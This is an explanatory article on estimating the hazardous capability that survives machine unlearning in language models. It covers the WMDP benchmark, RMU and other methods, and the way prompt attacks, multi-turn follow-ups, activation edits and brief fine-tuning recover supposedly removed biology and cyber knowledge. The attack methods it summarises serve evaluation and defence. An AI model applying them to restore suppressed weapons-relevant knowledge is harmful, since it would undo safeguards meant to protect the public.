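# Estimating the dangerous capability left in an AI model after unlearning when evaluators disagree

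## What unlearning removes and what "residual capability" can mean

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers first developed it for privacy, to handle cases where someone asks a company to delete their data after the company's model has already learned from it. More recently, they have applied it to knowledge that could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer system. These models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text by predicting what comes next. They store what they learn in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. No one can find a fact in the weights and delete it, so both removing knowledge and checking that it is gone are indirect, and evaluators often disagree widely about how much is left.

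Residual capability is the hazardous capability that a model still has, or that someone can get it to show, after an attempt to remove it. A capability is hazardous if it would give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A coding assistant may let a novice carry out a cyberattack that once took training, and a biology assistant may help a would-be weapon maker solve the laboratory problems that stalled earlier attempts. Such help requires more than knowledge, since a model may know the relevant facts and still lack the reasoning to put them together in the right order. But researchers can test for knowledge and try to remove it.

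### Refusal, unlearning and data filtering

Most developers rely first on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that, Li and colleagues argue, even a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful.

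In data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Li and colleagues object that an adversary can put the missing information back by fine-tuning, and that most people who use a model have no say over its original training data. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) add in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that training datasets are so large that finding every dangerous passage is close to impossible. Li and colleagues concede that the fine-tuning objection also applies to unlearning, at least for models whose weights anyone can download.

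Fine-tuning is a short round of further training that adjusts a model's existing weights using a small, chosen body of text. Developers use it to train refusals and to carry out most unlearning, and evaluators use it in recovery tests, which change the model and then measure the capability again.

An unlearning run usually needs two sets of text: a forget set (for instance, papers on dangerous pathogens) that represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set (for instance, general biology texts) that represents the knowledge to keep. Separating the two is hard because much of the knowledge is dual-use. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that a model may also rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts that were rightly retained. They argue that unlearning is better suited to protecting privacy, where the target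 is a specific piece of data, than to controlling a whole capability.

### The WMDP questions

To tell whether unlearning has worked, researchers need a measure of hazardous knowledge that they can share without spreading the hazard. The usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000; its authors come from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, among many others. It has three parts:

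- WMDP-Bio, with 1,273 questions, follows the path from the idea for a biological weapon to its testing, with most weight on agents that spread from person to person.
- WMDP-Cyber, with 1,987 questions, follows the stages of a cyberattack, from gathering information on a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in.
- WMDP-Chem, with 408 questions, runs from obtaining materials to deployment.

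The writers first set out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions that such an attacker would face. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. To keep the set safe to publish, the writers aimed at precursors, neighbours and separate components of the dangerous knowledge, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. The team immediately dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists checked every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay. Lawyers then helped check the whole set against American export controls.

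This makes WMDP a proxy, so its scores may not reflect more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this directly by testing a model, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had removed from the public set as too sensitive. Both times, its accuracy on these private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is fair evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge of the same kind, tested in the same format. Whether any multiple-choice score tracks the ability to do harm is a separate dispute. Researchers still use WMDP despite this, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new method on it and compares the results with RMU.

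### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues published along with the questions. It works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or a piece of one) and passes to the next layer. RMU corrupts these numbers when the text is hazardous and leaves them alone otherwise.

The procedure begins with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, as a record of the original activations, and training changes the other. The developer picks a fairly early layer and draws a random direction u, a list of random numbers scaled to length one, which stays the same for the whole run. Each training step then takes a piece of forget text and a piece of retain text and computes a loss, the quantity that training drives down. For the forget text the loss is

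L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

where M_updated(t) is the activation in the copy under training and c is a constant that sets how far out the target lies. Driving this down pushes the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point. For the retain text the loss is

L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

which penalises any drift from the original. The full loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets how heavily the second part counts. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They changed weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 only, and alternated between biology and cybersecurity text. They left chemistry out, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the cost to the model's general ability.

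The direction u can be random because the method works by making the activations larger. An earlier version steered them towards what a novice would know, but when the team analysed it, they found that the gain came from the larger activations, which later layers cannot process. As a result, the unlearned model tends to produce gibberish on hazardous topics.

RMU removed some knowledge that nobody wanted to lose. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, slipped only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its score on the test's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. The retain set partly explains this. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets were plainly different, but such text gives the method little guidance on how to separate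 introductory virology from dangerous virology.

The target knowledge may also still be in the weights. Li and colleagues themselves say that a method which edits three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review, sorts unlearning methods by their aim. Removal aims to eliminate the knowledge inside the model, while suppression restricts what the model outputs and accepts that it may still encode the knowledge. The review classes RMU as suppression.

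### The residual fraction

Raw scores are awkward to compare across models, because guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test. The residual fraction R corrects for this:

R = (score after removal − chance) / (base score − chance)

The base model is the model before unlearning, and the base score is its score. R is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than guessing and 1 if it does as well as the base model.

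Łucki and colleagues tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio. The base model scored 64.4% and the unlearned model 29.9%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives R = (29.9 − 25) / (64.4 − 25) = 4.9 / 39.4, or about 12%. Without that correction, the result would be 29.9 / 64.4, or 46%. Their fine-tuning test of the same unlearned model gives an R of about 95%.

Small differences in R deserve little attention. Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2%, which gives an R of 16%. The other "after" score, 29.9%, is 1.3 points lower, a difference of about 17 questions out of 1,273. If the 1,273 questions are treated as a sample of all the questions that experts might have written, the 29.9% score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. That alone means R could be anywhere from 6% to 19%. R is even less precise on WMDP-Cyber,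 where the base model scored only 44%. That is 19 points above chance, so each point gained or lost moves R by about 5 percentage points, twice as much as in biology. These uncertainties are still far too small to explain a gap between 12% and 95%.

A low R also doesn't show how the score was lowered. Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr-7B only to refuse questions on hazardous biology. It scored 27.9%, an R of 7%, which is lower than the unlearned model's, although nobody had tried to remove any knowledge from it. This is more striking because both teams counted whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, even where a user would have seen a refusal or nonsense, so a refusal was not automatically marked wrong.

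### Four quantities under one name

An evaluator can compute R from any score, and the choice of score determines what the result means. Evaluators of unlearned models may want to measure any of four things.

One meaning of "residual capability" is what the model shows under ordinary use. Evaluators measure it by asking the questions in a standard format, without changing anything, and counting the correct answers. The 12% is close to this measure, although the scoring rule uses slightly more information than a user would see.

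Residual capability can also mean the most capability that any prompt can draw out of the model. Prompt tests change only the input, and because evaluators can't try every possible input, the tests give only a lower bound. When a test finds no dangerous capability, unlearning may have removed it, or the evaluator may have put too little effort into getting the model to show what it can do, which is called elicitation.

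A third evaluator asks what capability returns within a stated recovery budget, meaning the data, training steps, money and skill that a recovery test allows. A figure for recovered capability is close to meaningless without its budget. A budget that allows no changes to the model gives the same answer as prompts alone, while an unlimited one would let an adversary teach any model the subject from scratch, so every model would fail. For a given base model, each of the three quantities is at least as large as the one before it, provided that each evaluator may also use everything the previous one could.

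The last quantity is the difference between the unlearned model and a never-exposed reference model, a comparable model trained without the forget set. This comparison is the oldest standard in the field. Ren and colleagues define the goal as finding, among all the models an unlearning method could produce, the one whose outputs are closest to those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. The zero point differs from that of R because a model that has never seen the forget set can still reason from general biology and rule out implausible options, so it will probably score above 25%. Leaving that much capability is not a failure of the unlearning method. The unlearned model may even score below the reference, as the loss of ordinary virology under RMU suggests.

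Łucki and colleagues think that comparing outputs is too weak a test for language models, since knowledge can remain in the weights without appearing in any answer. Evaluators can address this objection by putting the unlearned model and a model never exposed to the knowledge through the same recovery test and comparing the results. If the unlearned model regains the capability faster than the never-exposed model acquires it, unlearning did not remove everything.

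Producing the reference for a large model means repeating the original training run on slightly less data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive at billions or trillions of weights. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors have no access to the proprietary training data, a barrier that a larger budget would not remove. A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed by splitting the data into parts before training, so that the developer retrains only the part that held the unwanted material, but it doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way. Evaluators mostly work without the reference or use smaller models for which they can afford to produce one.

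Evaluators can correctly calculate very different results from the same weights. Suppose that a never-exposed version of Zephyr-7B existed and scored 38% on WMDP-Bio, rising to 40% after the fine-tuning that brought the RMU model to 62.4%. An evaluator interested in ordinary use reports that 12% of the capability remains, while one who allows fine-tuning reports 95%. A third compares the two models before fine-tuning and finds that the unlearned one scores 8 points lower than the never-exposed one. A fourth compares them after fine-tuning and finds that the unlearned one scores 22 points higher. The 12% figure is nearly irrelevant to a company about to publish the weights, but a company that serves the model only through its own interface and lets no one fine-tune it has good reason to care about that figure and about how much prompts can add to it.

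## The view that failing every prompt is good enough

When a company serves a model through its own interface, users can send text and read the replies, but they can't inspect or change the weights. Supporters of prompt testing therefore conclude that an evaluator should try the prompts a determined user might realistically send. If none of those prompts draws out the hazardous knowledge, supporters consider it unavailable for practical purposes, even if some of it remains in the weights.

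Prompt tests have other advantages. The evaluator examines the model that people will use, so nobody can object that fine-tuning taught it the answers. The evaluator needs neither the training data nor a reference model that was never trained on the material to be unlearned. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a weakness once someone finds it, so it does not need a permanent guarantee.

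### Eight methods under prompt attack

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with prompt attacks, and seven held up. The tests used WMDP-Bio questions and models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. The prompts presented the questions in the standard form, with worked examples, as conversations, as poems, in translation, without technical terms, and after irrelevant filler text in three languages.

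Models unlearned with RMU and two other methods scored close to their ordinary levels and kept their general ability. Scores also stayed low for models unlearned with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, and three other methods. But these four models had lost some general ability, which may partly explain their low scores. Whether TAR withstands fine-tuning is disputed.

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) was the exception. On ordinary questions it scored about 30%, about the same as RMU. When the team put irrelevant text in one of the three languages before each question, it scored 57.3%, against 66.5% for the base model, and the residual fraction R rose from about 12% to 78%. No other rewording had a comparable effect, and Jang and colleagues leave the cause to future work. An evaluator who tried only the other two languages might well have passed ELM.

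### What matching logits can rule out

Jang and colleagues also checked whether the models were computing answers but not outputting them. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and these scores determine what it is likely to write. The team marked each question in two ways. For output accuracy, they counted the model's next token as its answer if it was A, B, C or D, and gave anything else, such as a refusal or gibberish, the 25% expected from guessing. For logit accuracy, they ignored what the model wrote and counted whichever of the four letters had the highest logit as its answer.

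If a model had the right answer but gave a refusal instead, the right letter should still have a higher logit than the other three, and logit accuracy would be well above output accuracy. The two were close for most methods, so Jang and colleagues conclude that refusals and broken formats generally don't mask right answers in unlearned models.

RMU fits this less well. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were valid letters, but about 40% of those were right, which is well above chance. Counting the other 60% as guesses brought overall accuracy down to about 30%. RMU evidently leaves some knowledge accessible on the questions where the model can still give a valid answer.

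The match between output and logit accuracy also rules out only the possibility that the model computes the answer but doesn't print it. RMU scrambles the activations in an early layer, so both would fall even if later layers still held everything needed to answer. The 95% that Łucki and colleagues found after fine-tuning an RMU model suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

### Asking the model again

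Logits can miss knowledge in another way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, March 2026) tested what happens when a user doesn't accept the first answer. It compared RMU on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B with two methods that act on the model's outputs. Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does something similar more stably, by treating the forget text as examples of bad answers. Some versions also trained on a retain set.

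Pan and Wang took the letter with the highest logit as the model's first answer to each WMDP-Bio question. They then tried three follow-ups: asking the model to reconsider without saying whether it had been right, telling it when an answer was wrong and asking for another, and doing the same but also removing the wrong option. Removing an option raises the expected score from guessing on the missed questions from 25% to 33%. The table gives some of their results for Llama, with accuracy in per cent.

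| Version of Llama-3-8B | First answer | After "reconsider" | Missed questions, wrong letter removed | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| GA | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO with retain training | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 30.0 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 55.2 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 | 25 |

The GA model's first answers were no better than guesses. When its wrong answer was removed from the options, it got two thirds of the missed questions right. The base model did worse at this stage because it had missed fewer questions, presumably the harder ones. The GA model's ranking of the other three options still contained a great deal of knowledge, which a test that scores only the top answer would have missed entirely.

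A novice can't repeat that test, because only someone who knows the answer can say which letters are wrong. But anyone can ask a model to reconsider, and that alone raised the NPO model's score from 25.4% to 52.8%, an R of about 66%.

These GA and NPO models were badly damaged. Their MMLU scores were at or near chance, so no company would release them. Some may have been answering every question with the same letter, since several different models in another part of the study scored exactly 24.67%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chance-level score can't be trusted than that unlearning fails in a usable model. RMU, which left Llama usable, stayed close to chance throughout.

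Pan and Wang also put five earlier questions into the conversation, told the model whether each of its answers was right, and corrected the wrong ones. This raised the scores of GA and NPO models by up to 10 points. Five of the six Llama versions gained about 4 or 5 points even when the earlier questions were open-ended and on an unrelated subject.

The RMU version of Llama again revealed no hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after five WMDP-Bio questions. Pan and Wang think this apparent robustness may be rigidity rather than erasure. A company hosting the model might accept the lower score, but a biology student who asked about the wrong topic would find the model useless for the rest of the conversation.

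### When the attacker adapts

Jang and colleagues wrote their prompts in advance, but a real attacker can see which prompts fail and try others. RMU did much worse against this kind of attack. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used a second language model to write prompts and rewrite the ones that failed. They tested RMU, NPO and two related methods on a small Llama model, using facts about two invented authors. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed. Across the four methods, between 72.8% and 84.3% of responses revealed enough to count as a leak, compared with 87.5% for the base model.

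Asking the same questions in seven other languages, without any attack, gave a leakage figure of only 2.95%, so an evaluator who tried only translation would have passed these models. That low figure is uncertain, because a small model may answer worse in Hindi or Arabic even without unlearning.

Several of the models had also passed a comparison with a model trained only on the retain set. That comparison used only 40 ordinary questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

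The leak rates also call for caution. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak, a threshold low enough that some lucky guesses will have passed it. Because a program refined the prompts against known answers, the prompts may themselves contain parts of those answers. When the team checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35% to 93%. The test also used invented authors that the model learned about in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas knowledge of biology is spread across its whole training. The result shows that RMU can fail against an adaptive attacker, but not how often it would fail on hazardous knowledge.

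### One model, several verdicts

Evaluators ran into this kind of disagreement early. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama-2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. To measure success, they had GPT-4 judge how well the model continued passages about Harry Potter, and the unlearned model's "Familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original's.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight tests on that one model and got different results. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't bring the knowledge back, although the original model also performed poorly in those languages. Jailbreaks modestly raised Familiarity, as did including opening lines or summaries of the books in the prompt.

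Trivia questions revealed much more remaining knowledge. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse when choosing between two options. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the Familiarity metric favored this unlearning method. A high score requires words specific to Harry Potter, and Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid those words. In the 17 earlier papers that Lynch and colleagues surveyed, nobody had tested unlearning with a jailbreak or in another language.

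Exposing a failure of unlearning doesn't always take a clever attack. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used only coherent English questions on the benchmark's subject, with no optimised prompts or access to the model's internals. Small changes to the questions still brought back supposedly unlearned information, or damaged the model's answers on material it was meant to keep. Unlearned models were especially fragile when a query touched both the forget set and the retain set, which most benchmarks test separately. *Position* found this design of separate forget and retain sets in 82% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that it surveyed.

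They also warn that developers can fit an unlearning method to the test. Many benchmarks have no held-out questions, so developers may design the method while looking at the same questions later used to evaluate it.

Thaker and colleagues agree that all evaluations of language models are sensitive to wording, but point out that an unstable score matters more after unlearning than in a test of an ordinary skill, because it can mean the model still reveals what it was supposed to forget. They add that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to wording. These are good reasons to distrust a short, fixed list of questions, but a supporter of prompt testing can accept them and test a wider range of prompts.

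### Knowledge beyond the test questions

A model may fail on the forget text and still do well on other text that draws on the same knowledge. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, built surrogate texts to look for this. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set, found sentences that the fine-tuning made more probable, and reworked them so that the model represented them very differently from the forget set. They argue that a sound measure of forgetting should give similar results on the surrogates and the forget set.

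Jia and colleagues applied seven metrics to three models, three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic online comments and WMDP-Bio material) and two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, for a total of 126 comparisons. In 77 of them (61.1%), the average results on the two texts differed by more than half a standard deviation. The surrogates usually looked less thoroughly forgotten.

The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge than the 61.1% suggests. The novel produced 38 inconsistencies in 42 comparisons, while WMDP-Bio produced 22. In 7 of those 22, the surrogates looked more thoroughly forgotten than the original text, so the metric had understated how well unlearning had worked. Jia and colleagues also deliberately chose sentences far from the forget set, and the gaps shrank when they relaxed that requirement.

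Most of the seven metrics use token probabilities or internal activations, so the study doesn't show that a user could extract the knowledge. But it gives evaluators a reason to include questions some distance from the forget text. Jia and colleagues accept that the unlearning methods may be at fault rather than the metrics, but they think a good metric should report the worst result across both kinds of text.

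Yoon, Jun and No (June 2026) object in *Position* to calling this unlearning. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for closely matching a reference model that was never exposed to the forget set, which requires specifying that set precisely. WMDP doesn't specify such a set of training data, so in their terms a low score on it shows suppression.

They illustrate the difference with a company that trains a model on another developer's mathematical solutions without permission. Suppose the model later refuses every question from that collection but still solves hard problems better than it did before the training. The data still influences the model, but a test built from the collection would not detect it. A model that had learned from dangerous papers how to troubleshoot laboratory work could pass WMDP in the same way. Prompts could expose that skill, but only if the evaluator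 thought to test the model on new problems.

### Where suppression stops being enough

Yoon and colleagues consider the reply "Isn't it enough to not answer?" and accept that keeping the information from users is often sufficient if the aim is only to control what a system outputs. Their own standard, that an unlearned model should resemble a retrained one, wouldn't guarantee safety, since a retrained model can still give a dangerous answer that it learned from the retained data. A company hosting a biology assistant has little reason to want that resemblance if users can't get hazardous help from the model. Suppression may be all the company needs, provided that its prompt tests include adaptive attackers and long conversations.

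The company must also test the version that it serves. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which quantization, a routine way of making a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely, brought back information that developers thought they had removed. This can happen without anyone attacking the model. A prompt test run before quantization therefore provides little evidence about the model that people use.

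Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to recover the dangerous capability by fine-tuning as well as by prompting, and the developer can't recall or repair the copies. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a private model, so a developer that relies on prompt tests is also relying on its security to prevent theft.

Some companies keep their weights private but let customers change a copy of them by fine-tuning on their own examples. Prompt tests of the original model don't cover the altered copy. Screening the examples for hazardous text may not be enough. Pan and Wang note that researchers have seen unlearned knowledge return after fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data unrelated to the forget set.

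## The view that fine-tuning shows what unlearning has hidden

Suppose an unlearned model fails nearly every question about dangerous biology. Someone then briefly trains it on ten ordinary biology texts that don't contain the answers, and it answers almost as well as it did before unlearning. The texts can't have taught it the answers, so supporters of recovery tests conclude that the knowledge was in the weights all along and that the training only undid whatever kept it from reaching the output.

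Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them using data that has little or no mutual information with the removed knowledge. Low mutual information means, roughly, that reading the data would hardly help a person answer the test questions.

Supporters think the fine-tuning test matters even for a company that keeps its weights private. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares it to designing a building to carry several times its expected load. Testing a model under more stress than users can apply gives the developer some protection against attacks it failed to think of.

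One objection is that fine-tuning may itself teach the model the answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried to rule this out by retraining models on some facts and testing them on others.

### Ten ordinary biology texts

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU version, one they had unlearned with NPO, and the one they had trained only to refuse. They used 5 to 1,000 texts from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, with the residual fraction R in brackets. The base model scored 64.4%.

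| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before fine-tuning | After 5 forget-set texts | After 10 retain-set texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% (12%) | 62.4% (95%) | 61.6% (93%) |
| NPO | 29.5% (11%) | 47.4% (57%) | 52.7% (70%) |
| Refusal training | 27.9% (7%) | 57.3% (82%) | 57.0% (81%) |

The R of 95% for RMU comes from fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set, which is hazardous material, and is the team's best result with five texts. The 93% is better evidence for the supporters' argument because the retain set doesn't overlap with the forget set. After fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly. MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points. After 1,000 retain-set texts, all three models had recovered fully.

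The results on WMDP-Cyber were similar. Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, compared with 42.6% for the base model, so R rose from 15% to 95%.

RMU held up worse than refusal training, although safety researchers had turned to unlearning to overcome the weaknesses of refusal training. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, as refusal training does. They see signs of deeper removal in NPO, but NPO also did more damage, cutting the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. The comparison between methods is a little uneven because the team fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text and the other two on multiple-choice questions, which should, if anything, have raised those two models' scores on a multiple-choice test.

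Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without any training. They ran hazardous text through the RMU model and the base model, and calculated the average difference between their activations at each layer. When they removed that direction from the RMU model's activations, the model scored 64.7%, slightly above the base model. An outsider might not have the base model, and the best result without it was 54.6%, an R of 75%. Removing one direction per layer can't supply the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so for this model at least, the claim that most of the knowledge survived doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

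### Relearning from public articles

Ten biology papers might still contain some useful hints. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made sure that their fine-tuning text did not directly answer any question in the evaluation. They picked 15 WMDP questions that the model had unlearned, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from those articles.

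They then fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on these paragraphs. To test the models, they removed the four options from 70 WMDP questions, so the models had to write their own answers, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. The team also tried a form of unlearning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. In that test, the base model averaged 5.92, and relearning raised an NPO model's average from the minimum of 1 to 5.08.

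These scores are harder to interpret than multiple-choice accuracy. GPT-4 rated how relevant and good an answer looked, and a language model can rate a fluent answer highly even when it is wrong. In the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model writes broken text, so part of the rise in scores probably comes from the model writing fluently again.

They also found that RMU models relearned easily when the test was multiple choice, but they couldn't effectively get the models to relearn sentence completions. Similarly, when Łucki and colleagues attacked their RMU model with optimised prompts, the best prompts restored most of its multiple-choice score but not necessarily its ability to hold a conversation. An R of 93% on WMDP-Bio may therefore overstate how much usable help the recovered model can give.

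The cleanest evidence from Hu and colleagues comes from a test unrelated to weapons. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and then retrained it on passages from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model began to produce her name again, which it can't have learned from the retraining text. It did so in more than 70% of attempts when the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning went further.

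### How closely the text must be related

Hu and colleagues explain these results with a small experiment on lists of common first names. They trained a model to memorise the lists, some of which had "Mark" after "Anthony" several times, and then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the same lists, each cut off at "Anthony". The model started writing "Mark" after "Anthony" again, even though "Mark" no longer appeared in the training text. By the end of the fine-tuning, it did so in every trial when the original data contained seven repetitions of the pair, in 23% of trials with three repetitions, and in none with one.

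Their explanation is that unlearning makes each word of the forget text less probable but leaves the links between the words intact. When training makes one word probable again, the words the model had strongly associated with it come back too. If so, fine-tuning text that is more closely related to the lost knowledge should restore that knowledge more often, and in this experiment it did. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, and English lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it only 9% of the time, the same as gibberish.

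*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found a similar pattern on WMDP in models unlearned by representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. A few texts from the forget set or the retain set fully restored the knowledge, while Wikipedia text didn't. Łucki and colleagues describe their retain-set texts as "unrelated" to the hazardous knowledge, but those texts are still about biology, which seems to matter for restoring it.

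The same study also fine-tuned models on texts from one WMDP subject, biology or cybersecurity, and tested them on the other. In both cases, the fine-tuning brought back knowledge of the other subject. This is very hard to explain as new learning, because a biology paper contains almost nothing about breaking into computers. More likely, the unlearning had disrupted knowledge of both subjects in much the same way, so repairing one also repaired the other.

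*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as a hidden driver of relearning, so similarity in subject matter may not be the only kind that matters. If that holds for hazardous knowledge, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't rely on screening their data by topic.

### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

Most of these results come from a few models and a few unlearning methods. Che and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, applying eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions of the model during each run. Adding one public model gave them 65 models in total.

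The methods included RMU, ELM, TAR and RMU+LAT, which trains RMU against an adversary that disturbs the model's activations. Representation rerouting (RR) moves the activations for hazardous text into directions unrelated to their original ones, RepNoise pushes them towards random noise, and PB&J projects out the parts that matter most for the forget set. GradDiff trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

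To rank the methods, Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score:

S = [(fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy) − (fall in general ability)] / (base WMDP-Bio accuracy − chance)

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on MT-Bench, which requires long written answers. A perfect method would score 1, and the base model scores 0 by definition.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Each added the same text to every question, so that the text couldn't simply force particular answers. Computer searches produced four of these texts, and the team wrote the fifth by hand. The other six attacks altered the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted the 15% of its weights that seemed least important, and three fine-tuned it, either on Wikipedia text or on the WMDP forget and retain sets.

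The table shows the best version from each method. The accuracy figures are percentages on WMDP-Bio, where the base model scored 70%.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model | R after that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 87% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 71% |
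| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 89% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 87% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 24% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would have measured an R of 7% for RR, the top-ranked method, and passed it. After an attack on the model itself, RR's R was 91%. The best attack on the base model raised its score by only one point. This is a rough check, but it suggests that the fine-tuning texts added little to Llama's existing knowledge of biology.

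TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its score by more than 10 points. But it could barely write a useful answer about anything, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench, where the minimum is 0.10. Che and colleagues therefore call its resistance unremarkable, though other developers have kept building defences against fine-tuning.

The study's headline claim is that fine-tuning can undo current unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The listed settings include runs of 25 and 50 steps, so 16 isn't a strict limit. In the most striking result, a single step on 64 retain-set texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

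### Do the attacks exploit the same weakness?

Che and colleagues next asked how much the eleven attacks have in common. They made a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each attack, with each cell showing how many points the attack had added to the model's score. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can reproduce most of the variation in a table.

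Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in models' results, whereas about eleven would be needed if every attack exploited a different weakness. Che and colleagues describe this as robustness lying in a low-dimensional space, and they infer that the attacks work through related mechanisms. If they are right, evaluators could use a few well-chosen attacks in place of many.

The 89% probably overstates how well three patterns describe the attacks. Fine-tuning on WMDP texts raised scores by tens of points, while most prompt attacks raised them by only a few. Che and colleagues centred the figures but don't mention putting them on a common scale. Without that step, the largest gains dominate the analysis, and three patterns could reproduce most of the table while describing the prompt attacks poorly. Consistent with this, the strongest pattern separates fine-tuning on WMDP texts from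 all the other attacks.

### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

These similarities matter to a company that serves its model only through an interface, because it can't test prompts that attackers haven't invented yet, but it can fine-tune its own model. If fine-tuning results predicted how well unknown prompts would work, fine-tuning would give the company information that it can't get from prompt tests.

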